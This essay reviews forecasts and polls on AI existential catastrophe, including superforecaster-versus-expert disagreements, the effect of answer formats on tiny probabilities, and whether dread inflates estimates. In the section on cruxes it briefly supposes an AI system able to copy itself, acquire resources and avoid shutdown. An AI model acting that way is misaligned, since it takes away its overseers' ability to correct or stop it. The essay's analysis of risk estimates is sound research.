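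Participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays arguing that this century may be decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Participants also held regular one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise the other person's view.

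| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. One of the six mentioned a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap.

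Rosenberg and colleagues next looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the best of them would be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Simple arithmetic limits what any crux can do. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe if the event happened and if it did not, weighted by the probability of each:

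P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

One of the strongest cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to about 1 percent. By the formula, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09 percent if 2030 passed without one.

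Both groups thought it very likely (90 percent for the sceptics, 88 percent for the concerned) that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

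When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the gap between the groups was much smaller. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a severe outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. The groups disagreed partly about timing. If the sceptics' 30 percent were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3 points would fall before 2100, whereas the concerned group expected most of the danger this century.

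But the question had also become broader. It now included a halving of the population, a drop in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10, and outcomes caused by people misusing AI. On another broader question, whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the median was 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the sceptics. The concerned group's figure was about 30 times the sceptics', compared with well over 100 times for existential catastrophe by the same date. A broader definition therefore narrows the gap considerably, and most of the rest of the narrowing probably comes from the longer horizon and the inclusion of low well-being.

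As a group, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12 percent, but several described their own estimates as worryingly high, and one considered a 1 percent risk high.

### The 2026 panel

The institute's current project is larger and runs for years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer the questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the organisers now repeat some questions to track changes of mind, starting with the eighth wave.

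The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* begins with a comparatively small disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate of its probability was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

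The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts assuming neither scenario.

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
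|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and roughly 30 percent in the slow one. The same panel also expects rapid progress to bring great benefits, including an American life expectancy of 95 rather than 85 by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

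LEAP's 5 percent for 2100 is less than half the 12 percent that AI experts gave in the XPT for a catastrophe of the same size. The difference probably comes from who was asked, since it would be surprising if experts had become less worried while AI was advancing faster than they had predicted. The XPT figure comes from about 30 people in a tournament on threats to humanity, while LEAP's panel is more than ten times as large and includes many economists and policy specialists with no special interest in extinction.

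The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. The risks in the MIT study include discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" there can hardly mean the death of a tenth of humanity.

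The institute has also started to collect forecasts from AI models, which reached the accuracy of superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. In September, the median forecast of four leading models was 6 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, more than double the LEAP experts' figures. These forecasts may still reflect human fear or other biases, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk.

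### Alarmed experts or cautious superforecasters

Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration likewise started from the assumption that the world tends to change slowly. This approach has worked well for superforecasters, and the success of the no-change rule on the XPT's questions shows why. It works badly when something new is moving fast, and their poor forecasts of AI progress are what one would expect if they relied too heavily on past frequencies. Their reputation also rests on shorter-term questions than those about AI catastrophe. In one large forecasting competition, the average question was open for 214 days.

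The past gives no clear frequency for catastrophes caused by machines more capable than people. One possible comparison is with earlier technologies, none of which has come close to killing everyone. The concerned participants instead compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and pointed out that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Much of the disagreement is about which comparison to use, and no forecasting record shows which one is right.

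Underestimating AI progress explains little of the gap, however. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour completely would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. A superforecaster who accepts that AI is advancing faster than expected therefore has reason to raise a very low estimate severalfold. But the experts underestimated AI too, so by the same reasoning their estimates should also rise, and would still be about six times as high as the superforecasters'.

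There is also evidence that the XPT's experts were too alarmed. They gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from every cause the tournament covered, the most worried participants overestimated how many others agreed with them, and LEAP's broader panel gave a much lower figure. These results are consistent with a group that had gathered around a shared concern. Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar in both of their groups, where one of the most informative cruxes was whether a group's own peers would change their minds. They think people mostly treat such a change as a sign of new information, though deference to friends and colleagues would produce the same result.

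The evidence for dread in particular is weaker. If dread inflated the experts' estimates, those estimates should exceed the superforecasters' by more as the outcome gets worse, and to some extent they do. LEAP's experts gave the smaller disaster a slightly lower probability than superforecasters did, whereas the XPT's experts gave estimates more than five times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction. But disagreement about whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human survival would produce the same pattern, since such goals matter most for the worst outcomes.

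Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the collaboration argued over which side had more reason to deceive itself. One said that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, so the concerned group's heavier reliance on long arguments may not reflect a general preference for them. Another thought this was probably right but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. The same reader suggested that AI safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. Having more at stake is a reason to examine the concerned group's arguments more strictly, but it doesn't show how far off their estimates are.

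The public's answers fit the sceptical argument less well. Dread and unfamiliarity should both raise lay estimates, yet the public gave a deadly or very costly AI event about half the probability that experts and superforecasters did. This is most likely because most people expect less of AI in general. In LEAP's first three waves, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons. The public could still overestimate the chance of extinction, since fifty deaths may be too few to arouse much dread, but its estimate for smaller AI disasters looks too low.

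## How answer formats move estimates of a rare catastrophe

The XPT's organisers asked members of the public about extinction twice. The second time, they changed how people gave their answers, and the median answers were more than half a million times lower.

In the first survey, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages. They later showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

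| Median for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The original report gives 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from AI alone, but some later accounts give it as the figure for extinction from any cause.

The public's percentages had been between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that this first made him wonder whether the tournament had revealed anything that a survey of random people online would have missed. After the second survey, he thought the experts' and superforecasters' numbers deserved more suspicion too, because people who had given similar numbers had abandoned them so readily.

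### Why the answers fell so far

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. The organisers checked this by removing the rarest events from the list and asking again. Several respondents picked the lowest number offered, whatever it was. Karger said this could mean that they had a very poor grasp of small probabilities, or that they were trying to say the risk was very low.

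Percentages may also have pushed the first answers up. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances lie between about 5 and 95 percent, and odds used for lotteries. Someone who thinks in whole percentages also can't give an answer between 0 and 1 percent. The format probably matters less for practised forecasters. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, even though they answered in percentages.

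The same reader suggested that some people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" and use whichever number seems to express that. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalled a podcast interview in which she called herself an optimist about AI causing extinction but, when asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, said it was not zero, maybe 15 percent. Words for chance are similarly loose. Teigen (2025) asked people to complete a sentence about how much it was possible to win in a lottery, and most wrote $1,000. When the sentence said "almost impossible" instead, they wrote $1,000 again. Teigen's explanation is that such phrases also direct attention, either to the event happening or to its not happening. If numbers work the same way, a person could answer "2 percent" and "1 in 30 million" without changing their opinion.

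A risk also generally seems smaller when written as "5%" than as "1 in 20 people", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone looking for a number that feels tiny would therefore have to give a lower probability in odds than in percentages, which fits the direction of the XPT result. But someone who pictured actual victims when thinking in odds might find the danger more real and give a higher answer. Notation alone seems very unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.

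The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the organisers introduced the odds format and the examples together. They also gave the second survey to people who had already answered once, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high. A better test would randomly assign people to one of four groups, using either percentages or odds, each with or without examples. Another reader proposed a similar test, in which one version would list lightning deaths as 0.0003 percent and the other would use odds with only fairly common events as examples, such as a die landing on five. The follow-up with the shorter list shows that the examples matter when the format stays the same, but not how much of the fall they caused.

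Answers given as percentages aren't stable either. An earlier survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median estimate of around 15 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, more than seven times the XPT's 2 percent, though the most common answer was about 1 percent.

### Which format gives better answers

Examples of known risks can improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she could reason about whether stings kill more people than lightning does. Nobody can compare extinction from AI with lightning in that way, and Karger accepts that the lack of past cases is an important difference.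 The extra information respondents had when they gave odds therefore does not necessarily make those answers more accurate.

There is also a reason to distrust extremely small answers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

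Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a mistake, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 300 times the original estimate. Defending 1 in 30 million would require being almost certain of the reasoning, and few survey respondents can have had reasoning that reliable. This doesn't show that the 2 percent estimate is right, since it may be only a way of saying "unlikely".

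Merely asking people about a rare event may distort their estimates of it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the tournament's organisers, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. If so, a survey about extinction would tend to produce estimates that are too high, regardless of how respondents feel about AI.

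The organisers plan to study the problem by testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they compare tiny probabilities, and by setting questions in simulated worlds where the true answer is known. They also want to try asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than another, such as that of being struck by lightning. One reader suggested having people choose an order of magnitude and then a number. In 2024, Karger described early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about low-probability events gave more accurate forecasts than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger was not sure that the finding would hold up.

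### Were the experts anchored too?

The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5 percent, 1 in 10, 5 percent, 5 percent, "0 to 10%", 0.05 percent and 5 percent. Critics noticed that the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 ended up at 3 percent, close to the list's most common figure of 5 percent. One critic suspected that the experts had been subconsciously afraid to stray far from that figure, and that superforecasters were better at resisting its influence.

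The closeness is weak evidence of anchoring, though. Many of the earlier estimates came from the effective altruism community, and about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, so they might have given similar numbers without seeing the list. The AI experts' median also fell from 6 percent in the first, private stage to 3 percent later, away from the supposed anchor. Anchoring could also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22 percent, thought others had seen the list's 10 percent as the extreme opinion and had not wanted to go above it.

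A member of the organisers' staff, replying in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less for tournament participants than for the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters should be more fluent in probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that the effect on the public was so large that even a smaller effect on participants could be substantial. With a different format, people might now quote the median AI expert's estimate as 1 in 50,000.

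The reply is plausible as a prediction of what a new survey would find, but it is weaker as a defence of the estimates. An expert who has said "5 percent" for years may have first chosen that number because it was a natural way to say "small but serious" in percentages, and would then give the same answer in any format. Some superforecasters were also not at ease with small numbers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that seven of the tournament's 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero, and that six of those came from superforecasters. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low", which would be another case of using a number to express an attitude.

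The obvious test is to give experts and superforecasters the version with odds and examples, but Karger's team had not done so when Rodriguez interviewed him in 2024. ESPAI doesn't test this either, since none of Grace and colleagues' three wordings of the extinction question included such examples.

### What a median hides

Estimates vary much more within each group than the medians do between groups. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The estimates of all but two of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Grilo's figures imply that the middle 90 percent of nonzero estimates from all participants ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

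On an ordinary scale, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million both look like zero. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, they are three steps apart. Five invented answers show how much the choice of summary then matters:

| Answer | As a percentage | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | −7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | −5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | −2 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | −1 |
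| 1 in 2 | 50% | −0.3 |

The median of the five answers is 1 percent. The mean is 12.2 percent, nearly all of it from the last two answers. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, is about 0.09 percent. The mean is therefore about 140 times the geometric mean.

High answers pull up the mean, as they did in ESPAI, whereas the geometric mean is more sensitive to very low ones. If the least worried person says 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the geometric mean falls by a factor of four and the mean barely changes. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so anyone using it has to drop the zeros or replace them with an arbitrary small number. After Grilo dropped them, the real forecasts of the annual risk of extinction from AI had a median of 0.013 percent, a mean of 0.12 percent and a geometric mean of 0.005 percent.

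The example also shows how a change of format can sharply lower a median. Suppose the person who answered 1 percent meant only "possible but unlikely", and says 1 in a million when the question asks for odds. The median falls by a factor of 1,000, to 1 in 100,000, because one person out of five gave a different answer, while the mean falls only from 12.2 to 12.0 percent. The public's medians in the XPT could likewise have fallen by a factor of 600,000 or more while a large minority still gave high answers.

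Confidence intervals for a group's median don't show this kind of disagreement. Such an interval can be narrow when many people give the same round number, however far apart the rest are. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the tournament's 95 percent interval was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group, which readers could easily mistake for near agreement.

### Which comparisons survive

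The XPT's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in percentages, after the same briefing. If the format multiplied everyone's estimate by the same factor, the experts' median for extinction from AI would still be about eight times the superforecasters'. If the factor was larger for experts, the gap could disappear. The critic gave a hypothetical case in which asking for odds lowers superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The medians would then be 0.00038 percent for superforecasters and 0.0003 percent for experts.

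Some of the gap may well come from how the two groups handle small numbers. Nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 7.4 times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. For all causes together, the ratio was also much larger for extinction than for the much more likely death of a tenth of humanity. A reluctance to use very small numbers would produce this pattern, though experts might also be more pessimistic about whatever they study. Because that reluctance could explain why the gap grows for worse outcomes, the growth is even weaker evidence of dread. The experts probably are more worried than the superforecasters, given how differently the two groups argued, but the factor of eight doesn't reliably measure how much more.

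Comparisons of hazards within one group seem less sensitive to the answer format than the estimates themselves. The public's median estimate for AI was two fifths of its median for all causes when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds, even though both medians were much lower in odds. Part of that stability may come from respondents who picked the lowest number for both questions.

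Whether the public's estimate is above or below those of the other groups can depend on the format the public answers in. When asked for a percentage, the public put the risk from AI at 2 percent, about five times the superforecasters' median, which would fit the idea that dread and unfamiliarity inflate lay estimates. When asked for odds, it answered 1 in 30 million, more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' median, which would suggest the opposite. Only the percentage comparison uses the same format for both groups, and nobody yet knows whether the public's estimate would still be higher if both answered in odds.

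## Dread and the difference between worry and probability

Dread can explain high estimates of AI catastrophe only if it raises the probability people state, not just their worry. The process would begin when someone hears the question, imagines the disaster, perhaps with help from a film, and feels afraid. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that such feelings affect decisions about risk in their own right. Most earlier theories had assumed that people decide by working out how desirable and how likely each outcome is and then combining the two.

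Fear could make people pay less attention to how likely a disaster is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this effect in *Probability Neglect* (2002). A vivid picture could also make the disaster seem more likely through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein distinguishes the two effects but concedes that it is often hard to know which one is at work. Someone subject to probability neglect may fear a 1 percent risk as much as a 50 percent risk and still answer "1 percent" when asked for a number, whereas the availability heuristic would raise the number they give.

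### Paying to avoid shocks and cancer

Most of the laboratory evidence concerns probability neglect. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports the best-known experiment. Participants imagined an experiment with a 1, 99 or 100 percent chance of a bad outcome, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the outcome was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and for others it was a $20 penalty.

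In a related experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Some students read only that it was a risk of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The table gives medians for the penalty and the shock, and means for cancer.

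| Outcome to avoid | Price at the lower chance | Price at the higher chance | Increase in the chance | Increase in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 99 times | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 99 times | 1.4 times |
| Cancer, plain wording | $71 | $194 | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Cancer, vivid wording | $133 | $241 | 10 times | 1.8 times |

On the standard theory, someone who would pay $10 to escape a 99 percent chance of a shock should pay about 10 cents to escape a 1 percent chance. The median answer was $7. The arsenic results are much weaker. When the risk rose tenfold, the amount people would pay rose by a smaller percentage with the vivid wording than with the plain wording, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increase was almost as large with the vivid wording ($108) as with the plain one ($123). Sunstein also notes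 that people are fairly insensitive to differences between small probabilities whether or not emotions are involved. In one study he cites, people would pay about the same insurance premium for a risk of 1 in 100,000 as for a risk of 1 in 10 million.

Rottenstreich and Hsee's theory covers hope as well as fear, but its prediction about hope failed in a large replication. In their first study, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent preferred the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was 1 percent, 70 percent did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51 percent preferring the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when the chance was 1 percent. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online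 record of replications, lists no other attempt, and so no replication of the shock experiment.

Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, used real shocks. Their 37 participants lay in a brain scanner and repeatedly chose between a stronger shock with a lower probability and a weaker shock with a higher one. The team then fitted a formula from prospect theory, a leading account of how people make risky choices, which converts a probability p into the weight it carries in a decision:

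w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is lower, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median γ for shocks was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.70 that other researchers found for hypothetical losses of money. At that value, a 1 percent chance carries a weight of about 4 percent. People's prices for avoiding the $20 penalty imply roughly this weight, but their prices for avoiding an imagined shock imply a far greater distortion. Berns and colleagues' result suggests that painful outcomes need not distort decisions more than financial ones do. But the smallest probability they used was one in six, so fear could still have a larger effect at 1 percent or below, where many estimates of the chance of extinction from AI lie.

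The researchers told people the probability in all of these experiments, so none of them measured what probability people believed. Someone who weighs a 1 percent chance as if it were 4 percent still knows that it is 1 percent. Nobody can tell people the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they have to estimate it themselves. In a closer test, researchers would randomly assign people to read either a plain or a gruesome account of the same AI disaster, with the same steps leading up to it, and then ask them how likely it is.

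Other studies that Sunstein reviews do show that worry doesn't always follow probability. In one, people stated the most they would pay for risky investments. Their prices responded to the probabilities of gains and losses, but their reported worry hardly did. In another, people waited for a painful shock, and their bodily reactions depended on how strong it would be but not on how likely it was. A third compared nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas, which mostly doesn't. When the stated risk was identical, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat, and outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

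### Riskiness, regulation and severity

The classic psychometric studies have a similar limitation. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, participants rated how risky and how acceptable activities were and how strictly they wanted them regulated. None of these answers is an estimate of how often an activity causes harm.

The dread factor also partly measures severity, because its traits include fatality and catastrophic potential. In Hussain and colleagues' data, the component resembling dread correlated with rated riskiness at 0.82. That correlation may partly reflect fear, but it must also partly reflect the reasonable view that deadlier things are riskier.

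The severity of extinction can account for a great deal of worry. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a 50 percent chance of killing a million people means 500,000. Someone who worried in proportion to expected deaths would worry 160 times as much about the first, despite thinking it far less likely.

Writers on risk sometimes blur the difference between worry and probability. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* describes the unknown factor as a more cognitive assessment of probabilities, although its traits include newness and delayed effects, and none of them is a probability. The same paper also cites earlier research which found that people greatly dreaded nuclear war but thought it relatively improbable. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* notes that some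 research programmes have equated risk judgments with perceived probability alone, while others have also included severity or treated fear separately.

The confusion between worry and probability affects arguments about AI. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain cite the XPT medians for extinction from AI and conclude that the threat is low. They then suggest that a lack of education about AI is one of the main causes of public concern. But a well-educated person could accept the experts' median of 3 percent and be very worried by it. To show that the public is mistaken, one would need to know what probability worried people have in mind.

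Worry that ignores probability isn't always a mistake. Sunstein considers probability neglect less than fully rational when the odds are known, but he accepts that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. An AI catastrophe is closer to the second situation than a cancer risk with a known rate is.

### Where AI falls on the psychometric scales

Most studies that rate AI on such scales concern its everyday uses. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) asked 291 people, with an average age of 27, how risky AI was in general, for privacy, and for society (for example, the labour market, public health and education). The average answer was 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint. Participants rated AI's value to society higher, at 3.93. In the main study, which used applications people already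 knew, they rated medical ones, such as assisted surgery, as the riskiest. This surprised the researchers, but it would make sense if people take severity into account, since a surgical error can kill. The study had no dread scale and did not mention catastrophe.

Hussain and colleagues used the dread and unknown traits, and their list included artificial intelligence. But participants rated the term without a description, alongside vaccination and nuclear energy. Some may have thought of chatbots and others of human extinction, so a dread score for the term would not measure dread of AI catastrophe.

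Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to testing whether people think frightening things are more likely, because they asked about likelihood and risk separately. A representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 statements about AI in the next decade on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be. Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and benefit explained 96.4 percent of the variation in how positive or negative people found a development, while its expected likelihood was not significantly related to it. If people generally thought frightening things were more likely, the developments they liked least should have seemed more likely to them, but there was no such pattern. This test is rough, because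 the researchers chose the statements and may have included more plausible good developments than plausible bad ones.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the same team's comparison with AI experts, examined whether people who saw more risk in the developments also thought them more likely. Members of the public tended to, but the correlation was only 0.21, so differences in one rating accounted for under 5 percent of the variation in the other. Their likelihood ratings also had a weak positive correlation with perceived benefit. People who expect AI to change a great deal may expect both more risk and more benefit. Among the experts, the relation between risk and likelihood was too weak to distinguish from chance.

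### Nuclear weapons, aliens and AI

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction. Because the outcome is the same for each cause, any differences in worry must come from something other than how bad extinction would be.

People in the poll first said how likely each cause was to end the human race. Those who did not answer "impossible" then said how concerned they were about it. For AI, 10 percent answered "impossible". The likelihood and concern questions are easy to confuse because their results are often similar. The table shows the six causes for which YouGov's article gives both figures, as shares of all respondents.

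| Cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

More people were also concerned about a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent) than about AI, which came fifth of the nine.

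The lead of nuclear weapons is consistent with a role for dread, because people dread nuclear war intensely. But nuclear weapons are neither new nor strange, so their lead counts against the idea that AI worries people mainly because it is both. Alien invasion is a better test of dread. It would be catastrophic, involuntary and uncontrollable, and films have made it easy to picture, yet it came last. People apparently need to find a disaster plausible before its horror worries them much. An act of God is about as uncontrollable as a threat can be, but concern about it was 20 points lower than its perceived likelihood.

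Across the six causes, concern and likelihood have a correlation of about 0.9. Some of this comes from the poll's design, because people who called a cause impossible could not then say that it concerned them. AI ranked slightly higher for concern than for likelihood, where it came seventh of the nine. This would be expected if dread raised worry more than it raised perceived probability, but the differences are small for a poll with a margin of error of about 3 points.

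The results also suggest that naming a cause can raise people's answers. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific event seems more likely than a broader one that includes it. Similarly, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 51 percent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years from any cause. A named cause is easier to picture, so the availability heuristic could explain this. But the same effect would apply to pleasant or dull events, and it raised the figures for nuclear weapons far more than those for AI.

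An alarming introduction, by contrast, had no visible effect. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had asked two other questions before the one about AI. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The later poll dropped the question on intelligence and put the one mentioning "profound risks" after the questions on extinction. In both polls, 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned.

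### What dread can explain in each group

When asked for percentages, the public has not given higher numbers than experts, even though dread should inflate the public's estimates the most. In the XPT, the public's median for extinction was slightly below the AI experts', and in LEAP, its median for a smaller AI disaster was well below the experts'. Dread could still be raising the public's answers while something else, such as low expectations of AI, lowers them by more. In that case, correcting for dread alone would move the public's estimates even further from the experts'.

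One result in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* points the other way. The public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as likelier within ten years than the experts did. The answers were on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", so they can't be converted into percentages. The public's average ratings also varied less from one statement to the next than the experts' did. People who avoid the ends of a scale will rate unlikely events higher than others do, and likely events lower, even if they aren't afraid. This would explain why the public was also less confident than the experts that AI will improve health. General pessimism explains the results less well, because the experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI will favour certain groups of people. Dread may still have raised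 the public's ratings of the two catastrophic statements.

Extinction also doesn't seem to move the public as the dread account would predict. In the message tests of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, jobs and children were the strongest themes and existential risk was the weakest. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people remained concerned about AI's present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

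The best available evidence on whether dread raises AI researchers' estimates is that their mean estimate in ESPAI was higher when the question named loss of control. If dread caused the whole increase, it added about a fifth to the average answer, which would be a real but small bias compared with the disagreement among researchers. But both versions of the question mentioned extinction, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the thought of extinction itself raised the answers. The same reasoning applies to builders, and this evidence doesn't suggest that they dread AI more than other researchers do.

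Among experts, dread is most plausible in safety researchers, because their work involves thinking about the disaster in detail. But they also spend more time than most people thinking about how likely it is, so the experiments on probability neglect, which mostly involved people giving quick answers to unfamiliar questions, may not apply to them. A high dread score among them wouldn't show that dread had raised their estimates, since dread may be a result of a high estimate, as Sjöberg argued.

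Neglecting probability can lead people to treat a small risk as no risk. According to Sunstein, when researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. He adds that people sometimes think of themselves as safe to avoid anxiety. Superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities, which should protect them from treating a remote risk as a large one, but a forecaster who rounds the chance of extinction from AI down to zero may be making the opposite mistake and underestimating the risk.

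## How deep and how stable public worry is

About 45 percent of Americans are concerned that AI will end the human race, almost the same share as three years earlier. Figures in other polls range from 27 to 73 percent, mostly because the questions differ. Few voters treat AI as a leading political issue, and the share is barely higher among those who think AI is likely to cause extinction.

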